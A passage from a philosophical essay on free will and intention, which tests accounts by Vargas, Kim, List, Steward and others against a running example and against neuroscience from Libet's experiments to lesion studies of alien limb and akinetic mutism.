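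This seems right about Ana. To judge whether she walked past the shop freely on Monday, we would look beyond the instant her foot passed the door and consider her decision on Sunday, her choice of street, and whether she could still have responded to a reason to stop. But an action can take a long time without extending into the surroundings. Ana could lie in bed for an hour with her eyes closed and deliberate about whether to quit. A critic could also ask whether she controls any of the short processes that make up the long one. Gallagher can answer that control may belong to a process as a whole, as a cyclist keeps her balance over a stretch of road and not at any single instant.

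Manuel Vargas makes the dependence on surroundings part of his theory of responsibility. In *Building Better Beings* (2013), he holds that a responsible agent can recognise moral considerations and govern what she does accordingly. Against two common assumptions, he argues that describing this capacity requires looking at the agent's circumstances as well as the agent, and that it is not a single capacity she carries unchanged from place to place. He is partly responding to experiments in which small changes of situation greatly affect people's behaviour. On his circumstantialist view, Ana may be quite able to keep her promise to her sister while they are having lunch together, but much less able outside the shop after a bad day.

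Vargas bases how much ability is enough for responsibility on the purpose of praise and blame, which he takes to be helping people become better at recognising and responding to moral considerations. On his view, the right standard for a kind of situation is the one that would best serve this purpose. Dewey similarly counted our ways of blaming people among the conditions that shape their habits. Vargas's standard gives a principled answer to the question that Vihvelin's "suitable proportion" left open, but only for people who accept that blame has such a purpose. Someone who thinks that wrongdoers simply deserve blame will say that Vargas has explained when it is useful to hold Ana responsible, but not when she is responsible.

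Another worry is that the view excuses too much, because almost any lapse happens somewhere tempting. Vargas can reply that a reduced capacity may still be enough for responsibility. Ana may also be responsible for having walked down that street when she knew how it would affect her. A harder question is how circumstances affect self-control. A bad day may weaken Ana's self-control only by making her tired, just as the philosopher in the audience silenced Johanna by making her nervous. In both cases, the change is in the agent. Only cases like the sister's phone, where the help disappears and Ana stays the same, show that control is partly outside her.

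### Mistaking a cause for a part

Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa make this kind of objection in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2008). The book argues against the claim that thinking extends into notebooks and other tools, but its argument applies equally to intention. A process can interact closely with something without including it. For example, many thermostats contain a metal strip that bends as the room warms up. The bending depends on the air's temperature, but it takes place in the strip. Adams and Aizawa use the term "coupling-constitution fallacy" for the inference that something is part of a process because it interacts with that process.

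Defenders often answer that they mean influence in both directions. The studio affects Bacon, who affects the studio, and so on. This is not enough, because the metal strip also affects the room. When it bends, it switches the heating off, the air cools, and the strip bends back. If two-way influence made the surroundings part of a process, the bending would extend into the air after all.

The definition of minimal agency suggests a stricter test: things belong to one system if they keep one another going. The strip and the air fail this test, because the strip would survive without the air. Ana's smoking depends on having cigarettes at home, and they are there only because she smokes. So perhaps the packet in the drawer belongs to her habit, while the tobacconist, who would stay in business without her, belongs to its environment. Barandiaran and colleagues leave it open whether things that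 depend on an agent in this way are part of it. But even if they are, that does not make them part of the agent's intentions. A beaver and its dam keep each other going, and we might call the dam part of the beaver's way of life, but that is no reason to call it part of the beaver's desires.

A better reply is to ask what kind of thing we are talking about, rather than to argue from interaction. Bending happens to a piece of metal, but breathing is an exchange of gases with the air, so it isn't a fallacy to say that air is part of breathing. Control is like breathing in this respect. A driver controls a car only if turning the wheel turns the car. If someone cuts the steering cable, she loses control, even if she hasn't noticed and nothing in her has changed, because her control consisted partly of her relation to the car.

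This reply works well for control, and so for free will to the extent that free will is control over what one actually does. Frankfurt would answer, as he did about the locked shop, that the driver still controls her choices. That is true, but it doesn't give her control over the car. The reply works less well for intention, because the driver intended to turn left before the cable snapped and still intends to as she turns the useless wheel.

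### Intending what is absent

People can also have intentions about things they are not interacting with. Someone can intend to retire to Lisbon in thirty years, or to find a gold mine that doesn't exist. Someone who intends to write to an old teacher may die before starting the letter. It is hard to see how these intentions could consist in interactions with Lisbon, the mine or the teacher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a version of this objection to explaining all agency without mental representations. A cyclist may be able to steer by responding directly to the road, but a person who acts on plans for the distant future seems to need some way of representing it.

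James and Froese describe a gardener who is waiting for an important call from a hospital. She responds to the soil under her feet while staying ready for a call that has not come yet. Similarly, someone who intends to retire to Lisbon may engage with that plan through things near at hand, such as a savings account, a Portuguese course or a photograph on the wall. This fits Dewey's view that a distant aim remains a dream until a person turns it into a next step.

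But suppose a second gardener is digging beside the first, with an identical phone in her pocket, and isn't expecting a call. Only the first will drop her spade when a phone rings. Their present surroundings are the same, so the difference must lie in the women themselves or in their pasts. If it lies in their pasts, the past must have left something in the first gardener that makes her ready now. A defender of the relational view can call this a bodily readiness and deny that it represents anything. Even so, the readiness is in her, and it has much of the role that other philosophers gave to intention.

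Intention also depends on surroundings in a way that doesn't involve loops or feedback. Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that what people's words refer to depends partly on what they have encountered, and many philosophers have since said the same about thoughts. For example, Ana intends to visit her sister on Friday, and an exact physical duplicate of Ana appeared yesterday in another town. The duplicate would say the same words to herself, but she has never met Ana's sister and has no sister of her own, so she cannot have quite the same intention. This is a case of constitutive dependence, and it applies especially well to absent things because it requires past contact rather than present contact. But it affects which intention someone has more than whether she has one, since the duplicate has also made up her mind about Friday and will also look for a train.

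These objections defeat the strongest version of the relational view, on which Ana's intention is literally spread over her street and her kitchen. A weaker version, which fares better, holds that an intention is a state or readiness of the agent, that what it is about depends partly on what she has dealt with, and that her control over its outcome depends partly on where she is now. When her sister's phone runs out of battery on Monday evening, Ana still intends to stop smoking, but she has less control over whether she will.

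## Whether an emergent intention can cause anything

If Ana's intention emerges from processes in her brain, body and surroundings, as Van Orden and Holden said, perhaps those processes also produce her steps across the road, and the intention plays no part. It would then be like the shadow of a moving car, which follows the car but doesn't move it. The same worry applies to Bratman's plans, Sinhababu's desires and any other mental state that depends on nerve cell activity.

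### Weak and strong emergence

A whole often has properties that none of its parts has. Philosophers call such a property weakly emergent if someone could in principle derive it from the parts and the rules they follow, even if the result is surprising. John Conway's Game of Life is a standard example. It is a grid of squares that turn on or off according to the state of their eight neighbours. One pattern of five squares, the glider, travels diagonally across the grid. The rules contain no reference to gliders or travel, but anyone can work out where the glider will be by applying them to each square.

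A strongly emergent property is one that nobody could derive in this way, even in principle, and that has causal powers the laws governing the parts do not account for. In the 1920s C. D. Broad thought that chemical compounds had underivable properties, but quantum mechanics soon explained how atoms bond, and the example was no longer convincing. If Ana's intention were strongly emergent, some of her nerve cells would behave differently from what the physics of those cells predicts. No experiment has established such a deviation, though nobody can follow a whole brain closely enough to rule it out.

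Weak emergence is much more consistent with what scientists know, but in the Game of Life the squares of the grid cause everything that happens, so it is hard to see what the glider itself causes.

### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim turned this worry into an argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* calls it the main weapon against non-reductive physicalism, the view that mental states depend on physical states without being identical to them. List and Menzies (2017), in *My brain made me do it*, adapt it to free will:

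1. An action is free only if the agent's mental states cause it.
2. Anything that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause at the same time.
3. Mental states are not identical to physical states but supervene on them, meaning that there can be no mental difference without a physical one.
4. If an event has a sufficient physical cause, nothing distinct from that cause and simultaneous with it also causes the event, except in cases of overdetermination.
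5. So there are no free actions.

Suppose Ana's intention to avoid the shop causes her to cross the road. Then her crossing has a cause, so some physical state, presumably in her brain, was enough to cause it. Her intention is not identical to that state, so it would be a second cause, which the fourth premise rules out. Overdetermination would be an exception, as when two assassins shoot the same man at the same moment, but Ana's case is different because her brain state guarantees her intention, while the two shots are independent of each other.

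Believers in agent causation can reject the opening premise, since they take the cause to be Ana herself. Dualists and strong emergentists can deny that every effect with a cause has a sufficient physical cause. This denial may not defeat the argument, because List and Menzies also give a version that assumes only that causes are sufficient for their effects. If Ana's intention is sufficient for the crossing, and her brain state is sufficient for the intention, then her brain state is sufficient for the crossing. A strong emergentist could reply that the brain state is sufficient only because it gives rise to the intention. That reply is reasonable, but it also rejects the exclusion premise.

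Kim himself gave up the claim that mental states are distinct from physical ones. If Ana's intention is a brain state, it causes whatever that state causes. The usual objection is that many patterns of brain activity could realise the same intention, in Ana on different days or in two different people. A reductionist can answer that the intention is the property of having one of those patterns.

In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List replies that a physical property must have a finite definition in physical language. If there are infinitely many physical states, there are uncountably many sets of them, but a language has only countably many finite expressions, so almost all sets of states have no definition. This is correct, but it doesn't show that the set of states in which someone intends to cross a road has no definition, because psychologists did not pick their categories at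 random from all the possible sets.

### List's three conditions

Christian List thinks free will requires three things, which together are also enough for it:

- *Intentional agency.* The agent acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities.* The agent sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
- *Causal control.* The agent's mental states, especially its intentions, cause what it does.

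Sceptics look for these three conditions in physics or in the workings of nerve cells, and conclude that they are illusions. List replies that unemployment is real even though nobody would find it in quantum mechanics. It belongs to the level of description that economists use, and he places all three conditions at the level at which we describe agents. In his example, one taxi driver takes him to Victoria Station and another takes him to King's Cross the next day. A complete physical description of both journeys would hardly reveal what they had in common, but we can easily explain it by saying that each driver understood the request and intended to carry it out.

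He uses such cases to argue that the best explanations of human behaviour must include agents who choose. He also argues that we should provisionally accept as real whatever our best explanations require, provided it is compatible with the rest of science. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024), he applies the same conditions to machines.

This argument is strongest for intentional agency. Economists and psychologists describe people as having several options, but Gideon Rosen has suggested that merely imagined options might serve these researchers' purposes. List answers that decision theorists distinguish the options someone has from those she notices. The distinction is real, since Ana may overlook a bus she could catch or plan to visit a shop that has closed. But an available option may only be one she can take in Moore's conditional sense, which List considers too weak for free will.

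### A cause with the right amount of detail

List's defence of causal control uses an idea that Stephen Yablo introduced in 1992, that a cause should be neither more nor less specific than its effect requires. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) describes Yablo's example of Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. Yablo thought we should say that she pecked because the target was red. "Scarlet" would be too specific, since she would have pecked at crimson too, and "coloured" would be too general, since she would have ignored a blue target.

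List and Menzies express a similar idea with two conditions. *C* causes *E* if and only if:

*if C were to occur, E would occur; and*

*if C were not to occur, E would not occur.*

Their example is a flask that breaks because the water in it is boiling. The exact motion of every molecule was enough to break the flask, but it fails the second condition because the water would still have boiled and broken the flask if a few molecules had moved differently. The boiling meets both conditions, since the flask would have stayed whole if the water had not boiled.

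Similarly, if one of Ana's nerve cells had fired a thousandth of a second later, she would presumably still have intended to avoid the shop and would still have crossed. Without that intention, she would have stayed on her side of the road. By this test, her intention caused the crossing and the exact state of her brain did not, even though that state was sufficient for the crossing. The exclusion premise is therefore false if causing something means making a difference to it.

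Kim meant a different kind of causation, in which a cause produces its effect, as one billiard ball pushes another. The molecules strike the glass, and the boiling adds no further impact. List and Menzies reply that experiments test whether changing one thing changes another, and that scientists count this as evidence of causation without looking for any further push. This is a good defence of how scientists talk, but it will not satisfy someone who believes that causes also produce their effects and wants to know whether an intention does.

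They also compare Ana's intention only with an extremely detailed brain state. Neuroscientists might find a broader pattern of activity that occurs whenever she has this intention and never otherwise. The pattern would pass both tests, and Kim could then say that the pattern is the intention. That would not threaten the intention's causal role, but it would remove the reason for thinking that the intention makes a difference and the brain does not.

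The test also does not show which mental state made the difference. Given the same desires and beliefs, Ana might have crossed the road even if she had never decided to stop smoking. If so, those desires and beliefs caused her to cross, not a Bratman-style plan.

### Two futures from fixed states

List thinks free will requires alternative possibilities as well as causal control. He doesn't accept Moore's or the new dispositionalists' account of these possibilities. In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (2011), he argues that doing otherwise must be possible outright, and that it is possible even if physics is deterministic.

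In a small model, Ana is outside the tobacconist's at six o'clock. She and the street are in one of two exact physical states, *a* or *b*, which differ only in the positions of some molecules in her brain. Under the laws of nature, each state can lead to only one next state.

| Exact state at six | Exact state a minute later | Agent-level state at six | Agent-level state a minute later |
|---|---|---|---|
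| *a* | *c* | *D*: at the door, wanting a cigarette, undecided | *W*: walking on |
| *b* | *d* | *D*: at the door, wanting a cigarette, undecided | *S*: in the shop |

Psychologists would describe *a* and *b* in the same way, so both count as the agent-level state *D*. List calls a level deterministic if any two possible histories that match up to some time match for ever. The possible physical histories are

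(*a*, *c*) and (*b*, *d*).

These differ from the start, so neither ever branches, and the physical level is deterministic. The possible agent-level histories are

(*D*, *W*) and (*D*, *S*).

They match at six and differ a minute later, so the agent level is not deterministic. Ana's agent-level state still supervenes on her physical state, because it never differs unless her physical state also differs.

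The model proves that several futures can be possible given the agent-level facts even when only one is physically possible, but it doesn't prove that human beings are like Ana in the model. List accepts that a deterministic psychology would refute his view, but he thinks such a psychology is unlikely because factors such as genes and upbringing only change the probability of what people do. This evidence is not strong, because psychologists would also find only probabilities if they had overlooked some of the psychological facts.

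### Whether the openness is real

Critics say that Ana's two futures are open only in the sense that an inexact description of her fits both. On their view, she is in fact in state *a* or state *b*, and describing her less exactly does not give her another option. Similarly, the description "shuffled pack" fits a pack with any of the 52 cards on top, but if the top card is the seven of clubs, it can't still turn out to be the queen of hearts.

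List replies that the objection relies on the exact physical state, which the definition of agent-level indeterminism properly leaves out. He could add that the order of the cards is the same everyday kind of fact as their being shuffled, whereas the positions of molecules are not psychological facts. He also points out that there may be no most basic level. He and Marcus Pivato have described a hypothetical but consistent world with endless levels, alternately deterministic and indeterministic, where it would make no sense to ask whether the world is deterministic overall. This second reply would not help if our world has a deterministic bottom level, which is the case that worries his critics.

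List finds support in how people use the word "can". On Angelika Kratzer's account, "can" always means "can in view of" certain facts. A traveller may be able to get from London to Paris by train in view of the timetable, but not in view of her bank balance. Likewise, a judge who asks whether a murderer could have acted otherwise doesn't mean in view of every earlier physical event. This is plausible about the judge, but Kratzer's account also allows a philosopher to ask what Ana can do in view of the whole physical past. List therefore also has to show why responsibility depends on the judge's question rather than the philosopher's.

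If Ana is in state *a*, then "she could go in" is true in the model only because people in the same agent-level state could have been in *b*. Peck argues in *A Critique of Compatibilist-Libertarianism* that List is therefore still committed to the hypothetical kind of possibility he meant to avoid. This matters because, as *No Easy Compatibilism* describes, compatibilists who say that people could have done otherwise usually have to deny that the past is fixed or that the laws are, and many philosophers are unwilling to do so. List seemed to avoid this problem, but Ana could have gone in under the same laws only if her exact physical past had been different.

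Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, offers a probabilistic model based on assumptions he says List must accept. In this model, physical determinism makes it impossible for the agent to do otherwise. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* uses an invented example, the "atomic slit case", to argue that physical information bears on what an agent can do.

A similar difficulty arises if a scanner in the tobacconist's back room can tell *a* from *b*, and at six its screen correctly shows "b". List counts an agent's large-scale surroundings as part of the agent-level state, and a readable screen is large-scale. If the screen belongs to that state, only one future is now open to Ana, so switching on the scanner took away her freedom without affecting her at all. List could exclude the screen because Ana cannot see it and it plays no part in explaining what she does. But then he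 would have to say that she can still walk on, even though anyone in the back room can see that she won't.

Luck is also a problem. *D* includes all of Ana's values and desires, and it can be followed by her going to the shop or going past it, so nothing in her psychology explains why she did one rather than the other. List answers that an open choice need not be random. Martin Luther could have renounced his criticism of the Church, but refusing was the only option he fully endorsed. This explains why the refusal was Luther's own, but not why he refused when someone with exactly his convictions could have given way.

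Moving the fork later, after Ana has formed an intention to walk on, creates a different problem. List says that she must walk on in the closest possible situations in which she has that intention, but may go inside in more remote ones. The closer the situations in which she goes inside, the less her intention controls what she does.

### Steward and Mitchell on living agents

The philosopher Helen Steward thinks freedom requires a future that is not already fixed. In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), she argues that to act is to settle something that nothing had settled before. When Ana steps off the kerb, she settles where and when her foot lands. If determinism were true, the distant past would already have settled both, and neither she nor any other animal would ever act. Steward concludes that determinism is false, since people and many other animals plainly do act. In her view, the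 model with states *a* and *b* contains no choice, because by six o'clock nothing is left for Ana to settle.

Steward's view makes the existence of agents depend on physics. List asks readers to imagine that next week's *Nature* reports that the universe is deterministic. He expects people would go on deliberating and holding one another responsible. He is surely right, and few would conclude that nobody had ever acted. Steward can reply that we would have good reason to doubt the report, but most people would sooner revise their idea of action.

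In *Free Agents* (2023), the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell draws on biology to argue for a related view. He holds that physics leaves some fine details of events undetermined, and that evolution has produced organisms whose organisation influences how those details turn out. Nerve cells are noisy, and many different patterns of input can make a cell fire, so the exact details often matter less than what the pattern means to the animal. On this view, a random event in Ana's brain need not determine what she does, because her brain's organisation, including what she has resolved to do, affects what the event leads to.

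It is uncertain how much indeterminism there is in physical events. Standard quantum mechanics gives a photon an even chance of passing through a half-silvered mirror, but on other interpretations hidden facts determine its path. List also notes that there is little agreement about whether such small events grow large enough to affect behaviour.

Kim's problem remains even if physics is indeterministic. Suppose that, according to the laws of physics, the exact state of Ana's brain and surroundings gives her a 70 per cent chance of walking on. If her intention raises this to 90 per cent, those laws are wrong about her, and the intention is strongly emergent. If the chance stays at 70 per cent, the physical state had already fixed it, and Kim can ask what the intention contributed. List and Menzies show that the exclusion argument can use high probabilities in place of sufficient causes. Mitchell's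 best reply is that Ana's organisation is part of her physical state and makes a difference to the chances. This is a good reply, but it would work equally well if physics were deterministic.

### Independence without a faculty

Intentions would have the most independence if they were strongly emergent, because they could then change what nerve cells do. This would not necessarily make the will a faculty. If only acts of choosing had this new power, the will would be close to the one Scotus described, but choosing would not be special if plans, pains and memories had the power too. Steward holds that the whole animal has the power to settle things, so on her view Ana is independent in a way that her intention is not.

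List and Menzies argue for a more modest kind of independence, which requires no new physics. Ana's intention can explain her crossing whichever exact brain state realises it, even if the intention consists entirely of desires and beliefs. Of these answers, theirs is the most promising way to give intention a causal role of its own without a separate faculty, and it doesn't depend on List's more doubtful claim that two futures are open. But cravings have the same independence. If Ana would have bought cigarettes on Thursday whichever exact brain state realised her craving, and would have walked on if she hadn't had the craving, then it caused the purchase in the same way that her intention caused Monday's crossing.

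## What experiments on brains and behaviour show

If the will is a separate mechanism in the brain, an electrode in the right place might make Ana decide to cross the road without changing anything she wants. An injury there might leave her able to walk, wanting to stop smoking and judging that she should, but unable to make up her mind. If control instead arises from brain, body and surroundings working together, as the interaction view holds, damage in many places should disturb it, and no single site should produce a whole decision. Changing a person's situation should also often change what she does, even if her intentions stay the same.

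Neither side has to accept these predictions. Aquinas held that the will has no bodily organ, so he would not have expected electrodes to locate it. Someone who thinks control is spread out can allow that some parts matter more than others. The experiments can make one view more plausible than the other, but they are unlikely to refute either.

### Libet's clock

*Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983) reports the best-known experiment on the timing of intention. The American physiologist Benjamin Libet and his team asked students to watch a spot of light circle a screen every 2.56 seconds, and to flex their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it. After each movement, the student reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow negative drift in voltage that can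 begin a second or more before people move of their own accord. The drift is hard to see in a single trial, so the team averaged 40 movements at a time. Five of the six students gave usable data.

When the students said they had planned none of the movements in a series, the readiness potential began about 350 milliseconds before the reported urge. When they said they had planned some, it began about 800 milliseconds before. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can start to initiate a voluntary act before the person is aware of deciding on it. Some later writers inferred that conscious decisions don't cause people's movements at all.

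Even if we accept the timings, they are evidence about consciousness more than about whether the will is a separate power. A follower of Scotus could say that the students willed the movement when the potential began and noticed a moment later, while a follower of Dewey could say that no single event started the movement. The result mainly counts against the view that a conscious act of will starts each movement at the instant the person feels it.

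According to *The performance of mind*, the students had also consciously intended to move their fingers before the potential began, since they had agreed to do so. Only their awareness of the exact moment came late. This agrees with Gallagher's view that the fraction of a second before a movement is the wrong place to look for free will, and with Bratman's view that plans leave such details for later. The reply is good, but Libet did not test whether the earlier decision caused the movements, so his data give it no positive support.

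### Noise that crosses a threshold

For decades most researchers assumed that the readiness potential shows the brain preparing a movement. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that its early part is mostly noise. In their model, activity in the motor system drifts up and down, and the person moves when it happens to cross a threshold. Over each short interval Δt, the activity *x* changes by

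*Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt*

*I* is a weak, steady push that comes from the general instruction to move at some point. The leak *k* drains activity away, *ξ* is a random number drawn afresh at each step, and *c* sets the size of the noise. Schurger and colleagues used *I* = 0.11, *k* = 0.5, *c* = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.298. Without noise, the activity would settle at

*I/k = 0.11/0.5 = 0.22,*

which is too low to produce a movement. With noise, it varies around that level with a standard deviation of *c*/√(2*k*) = 0.1, so an ordinary upward fluctuation is enough to cross the threshold. The instruction brings the person close to moving, and chance largely determines when she moves.

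This also explains why the average looks like a gradual build-up. Suppose a river rises and falls at random and floods a few times a year. Averaging the water level over the hours before every flood would produce a smooth upward curve, even though nothing was yet leading to a flood when the curve began to rise. Researchers who align brain recordings to the moment of movement similarly select the fluctuations that ended in movement.

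Schurger and colleagues fitted the model's settings to how long people waited before moving, then used the same settings to predict the shape of the readiness potential. The prediction accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in the average curve from 14 people. In a second experiment, people had to move as soon as they heard an unpredictable click. If the noise is always there, people should respond faster to a click when activity already happens to be near the threshold. As expected, for the fastest third of responses, the voltage was already more negative during the half-second before the click, when nobody could have been preparing for it.

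If the model is right, the nearest thing to a decision is the crossing of the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the movement, and the start of the readiness potential is not an unconscious decision. People in this experiment reported their urge at about the time of the crossing. This removes Libet's main reason for thinking that the brain decides first. The model doesn't show that the felt urge causes the crossing. It also doesn't support the idea of a separate will, because a small fluctuation determines when people move, just as a critic said it might determine which pack of gum Ana takes.

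*Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* (Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes, 2023) examines how much of the evidence depends on noise. A rival model, with a steady rise whose speed varies from trial to trial, can produce a similar curve and similar waiting times. *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018) compares people who chose when to skip a trial with people who skipped on instruction. Brain activity became more similar across trials before the self-chosen skips, which suggests a consistent process of preparation as well as noise.

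### Choices with something at stake

Flexing a wrist for no reason is a poor example of free will, so Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, compared arbitrary choices with important ones in the same 18 people. In each trial, two charities appeared on a screen. In some blocks, participants pressed a key to choose which should receive $1000. In others, both charities would receive $500 whichever key they pressed. Participants evidently took the difference seriously, spending an average of 2.33 seconds on the important choices and 0.99 seconds on the arbitrary ones. Their important choices matched their earlier ratings of the charities 91 per cent of the time, and their arbitrary choices only 52 per cent.

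Maoz and colleagues found a clear readiness potential before the arbitrary choices but detected none before the important ones. In the last second before people pressed the key, the average downward slope was about seven times steeper for arbitrary choices. Showing that the potential was absent before important choices is harder than showing that it was smaller. The evidence for its absence was inconclusive in the original analysis, and moderate, at about three to one in favour, when they measured the voltage against a later baseline. Five of the 18 people also showed a significant slope before important choices.

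The result fits the noise model, in which random fluctuations should matter less when a person has reasons to prefer one option. It is a strong reason not to apply Libet's finding to Ana's decision to stop smoking. But the result doesn't show that conscious deliberation settles important choices, because other brain activity that people are unaware of could still precede them.

The readiness potential also precedes movements that serve a purpose. In *Neural Mechanisms of Self-Generated Action Sequences*, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026) recorded 25 people, two of whom they later excluded, as they moved coloured balls between pegs to reach a target arrangement. In a control condition, participants followed instructions one move at a time without seeing the target. The potential was stronger when they worked out the moves themselves, especially before the first move of a sequence, so planning seems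 to contribute to the signal. These results don't directly conflict with Maoz's, because Maoz varied how much a choice mattered, while Seghezzi and Haggard varied whether participants worked out the moves themselves. Together, though, the two studies make it hard to treat the readiness potential as a marker of only one kind of decision.

### Catching an intention before the act

Libet's students reported their urges only after they had moved, so the movement itself may have affected what they remembered. In a newer method, researchers interrupt people with a tone and ask whether they were about to act. In *Probing for intentions* (Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz, 2025), participants pressed a key whenever they liked after about three seconds, but had to hold back if they heard a tone. They then said whether they had been preparing to move. Among the 20 people whose recordings the team analysed,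 the readiness potential just before the tone was no larger when they answered yes than when they answered no. The data were about eleven times more probable if there was no difference than if there was one.

The potential was larger when the tone came too late for people to stop themselves. When Gavenas and colleagues deliberately mixed these late trials with the "yes" trials, a difference between "yes" and "no" appeared. This may explain why some earlier studies linked the potential to awareness.

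Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026), in *Action fluency and conscious intention*, reached the opposite result with a more natural task. In two experiments, 51 people typed as many words as they could from a category such as animals. When a tone sounded between words, they said whether they had been about to type a word, and which one. Huang and colleagues estimate that conscious intentions were present more than a second before typing would have begun. In the 26 people whose brain recordings they analysed, activity resembling the readiness potential was stronger before tones that interrupted an intention.

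Differences between the tasks may explain the disagreement. Someone who is about to type "giraffe" has a definite word in mind, while someone waiting to press a key has little to be aware of except an urge. The one-second estimate also depends on a model of when people would have typed, because the tone prevented them from typing at their own pace. Some typists may have been too far along to stop, a problem that Gavenas and colleagues tried to remove. Huang and colleagues did exclude a few responses that seem to have come from people who carried on typing. It is still unsettled whether the readiness potential is closely connected to awareness of intending.

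A brain–machine interface let researchers separate intending from moving. Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, worked with a 27-year-old man whose spinal injury had paralysed his hands. An implant with 96 electrodes read activity in his primary motor cortex, the last cortical area on the route to the muscles. When the interface detected that he was trying to close his hand, a device stimulated his forearm and the hand closed. Over 12 sessions, the researchers sometimes switched off the stimulation, so that he intended to move but his hand did not move. At other times they closed his hand when he had not intended it.

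One patient's motor cortex became active at almost the same time as he reported intending to move, give or take about 120 milliseconds. Earlier recordings from other patients showed changes in frontal areas 700 to 1,500 milliseconds before the reported intention. Noel and colleagues suggest that the experience of intending may coincide with a late step, when slowly accumulating activity turns into a command to move.

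The man also placed his intention about 200 milliseconds earlier when his hand didn't move than when it did. The felt time of an intention is therefore partly reconstructed afterwards, which is another reason to treat Libet's clock readings cautiously. These results come from one man with years of practice on the device, and the recordings show only that the activity and the experience were correlated. Eight of 66 nerve cells varied with the reported time of intention, but chance alone would produce about three at the threshold the researchers used.

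The man could clearly intend to close his hand even though it stayed still. This counts against the idea that the movement is part of the intention, though Thompson could describe him as failing at an action he had begun. The case doesn't show that his intention was anything more than a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it.

### Urges from an electrode

Surgeons sometimes stimulate the brains of awake patients to find out which areas they must spare. *Functional organization of human supplementary motor cortex studied by electrical stimulation* (Itzhak Fried and colleagues, 1991) describes 13 people with epilepsy who had electrodes on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. Stimulation there sometimes gave them an urge to move a particular part of the body, or a feeling that it was about to move. A stronger current at the same place could produce the movement itself.

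Michel Desmurget and colleagues (2009), in *Movement intention after parietal cortex stimulation in humans*, studied seven patients during brain surgery. Stimulating the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, gave patients a strong wish to move a hand, arm or foot, or to speak. With more current, patients believed they had moved, although their muscles showed no activity. Stimulating the premotor cortex, further forward, made patients' mouths and limbs move, but the patients firmly denied having moved.

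At most, the surgeons produced a desire to act at once, without the commitment that distinguishes Ana's decision from her craving for a cigarette. That desire is close enough to an intention that the findings look like what a believer in a separate will would predict. But the patients themselves used words like "urge" and "desire", and Ana's craving is also an urge. None of the patients weighed two options and found that the current had decided between them. If asked why he wanted to move his hand, a patient could have said little more than that he felt like it.

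The experiments don't refute the interaction view either. An electrode in the visual cortex can make a person see flashes of light, but ordinary seeing still involves eyes and things to look at. The current also spreads along neural connections, so the area the surgeon stimulates may not be the only one active.

### Losing the will to act

Brain damage provides a better test. Akinetic mutism comes closest to a loss of the will alone. Patients are awake and not paralysed but hardly ever move or speak. In alien limb syndrome, by contrast, an arm or leg makes apparently purposeful movements that the patient has not willed. According to *Alien limb in the corticobasal syndrome*, one hand may interfere with what the other is doing, or reach out and grasp things on its own.

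In *Lesion network localization of free will*, Ryan Darby and colleagues (2018) collected 28 published cases of akinetic mutism and 50 of alien limb. The injuries were in many different parts of the brain. The researchers used a map of connections in healthy brains to see what each injured place is normally linked to. The injuries behind akinetic mutism all fell within a network connected to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Those behind alien limb fell within a separate network connected to the precuneus, which is on the inner surface towards the back of the brain.

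This result partly supports each side. The scattered injuries suggest that control depends on many places at once, but the two networks show that it isn't spread evenly through the brain. The location of the second network is also somewhat uncertain. *Alien limb syndrome* reports that, in a group of patients with corticobasal syndrome, a degenerative disease, the presence and severity of alien limb were associated with changes around a frontal lobe area involved in preparing movements. But the review also says that damage further back can cause it. According to *A Critical Review of Alien Limb-Related Phenomena*, the few brain-imaging studies contradict one another, partly because they looked at very different movements.

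*Alien Hand Syndrome* (Schaefer, Heinze and Galazky, 2010) used brain imaging to compare willed and unwilled movements of the left hand in a patient whose hand sometimes moved against their wishes. Both involved a similar network, including the motor and premotor cortex. The only clear difference was extra activity in part of the right frontal lobe during the unwanted movements. If willing were a separate process that starts voluntary movements, we might have expected the extra activity during the willed movements. But this is one patient with a degenerative disease, and the extra activity could reflect surprise or an attempt to stop the hand.

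These cases separate several things that usually go together:

| Case | Feeling of intending | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Parietal stimulation | Present | Absent |
| Premotor stimulation | Absent | Present |
| Paralysed man, muscle stimulation switched off | Present | Absent |
| Paralysed man, hand closed by the device alone | Absent | Present |
| Alien limb | Absent | Present |
| Akinetic mutism | Apparently absent | Mostly absent |

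A defender of a separate will needs a case in which someone has lost only the power to decide. Akinetic mutism may not be such a case. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a woman who recovered from the condition and recalled that her mind had been empty and that she had had nothing to say. If other patients are like her, they lose their desires as well as the power to decide, as Hobbes or Sinhababu would expect. Patients who cannot speak cannot tell anyone what they want, so it is hard to know how typical she was.

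Surgeons sometimes remove tissue from the supplementary motor area, the region Fried's team had stimulated, and patients may then stop moving and speaking spontaneously. *The collapse of the wave function as the mediator of free will*, an otherwise speculative paper about quantum physics, cites a report that such patients regained their will to act after 11 days to three months. If that is typical, the region contributes to starting actions, but other parts of the brain can take over.

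Even a clean result would not by itself establish that a faculty exists. A blown fuse can darken a house even though fuses don't produce light. Similarly, a network can be necessary for every decision because it keeps a person alert or makes goals feel worth pursuing, even if choosing is not its specific function. To count as a faculty in the philosophers' sense, it would have to make the choices itself, whether about gum, cigarettes or careers. Darby's two networks separate starting an action from feeling responsible for it, a division that neither Aquinas nor Scotus made.

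### Patients who use whatever they see

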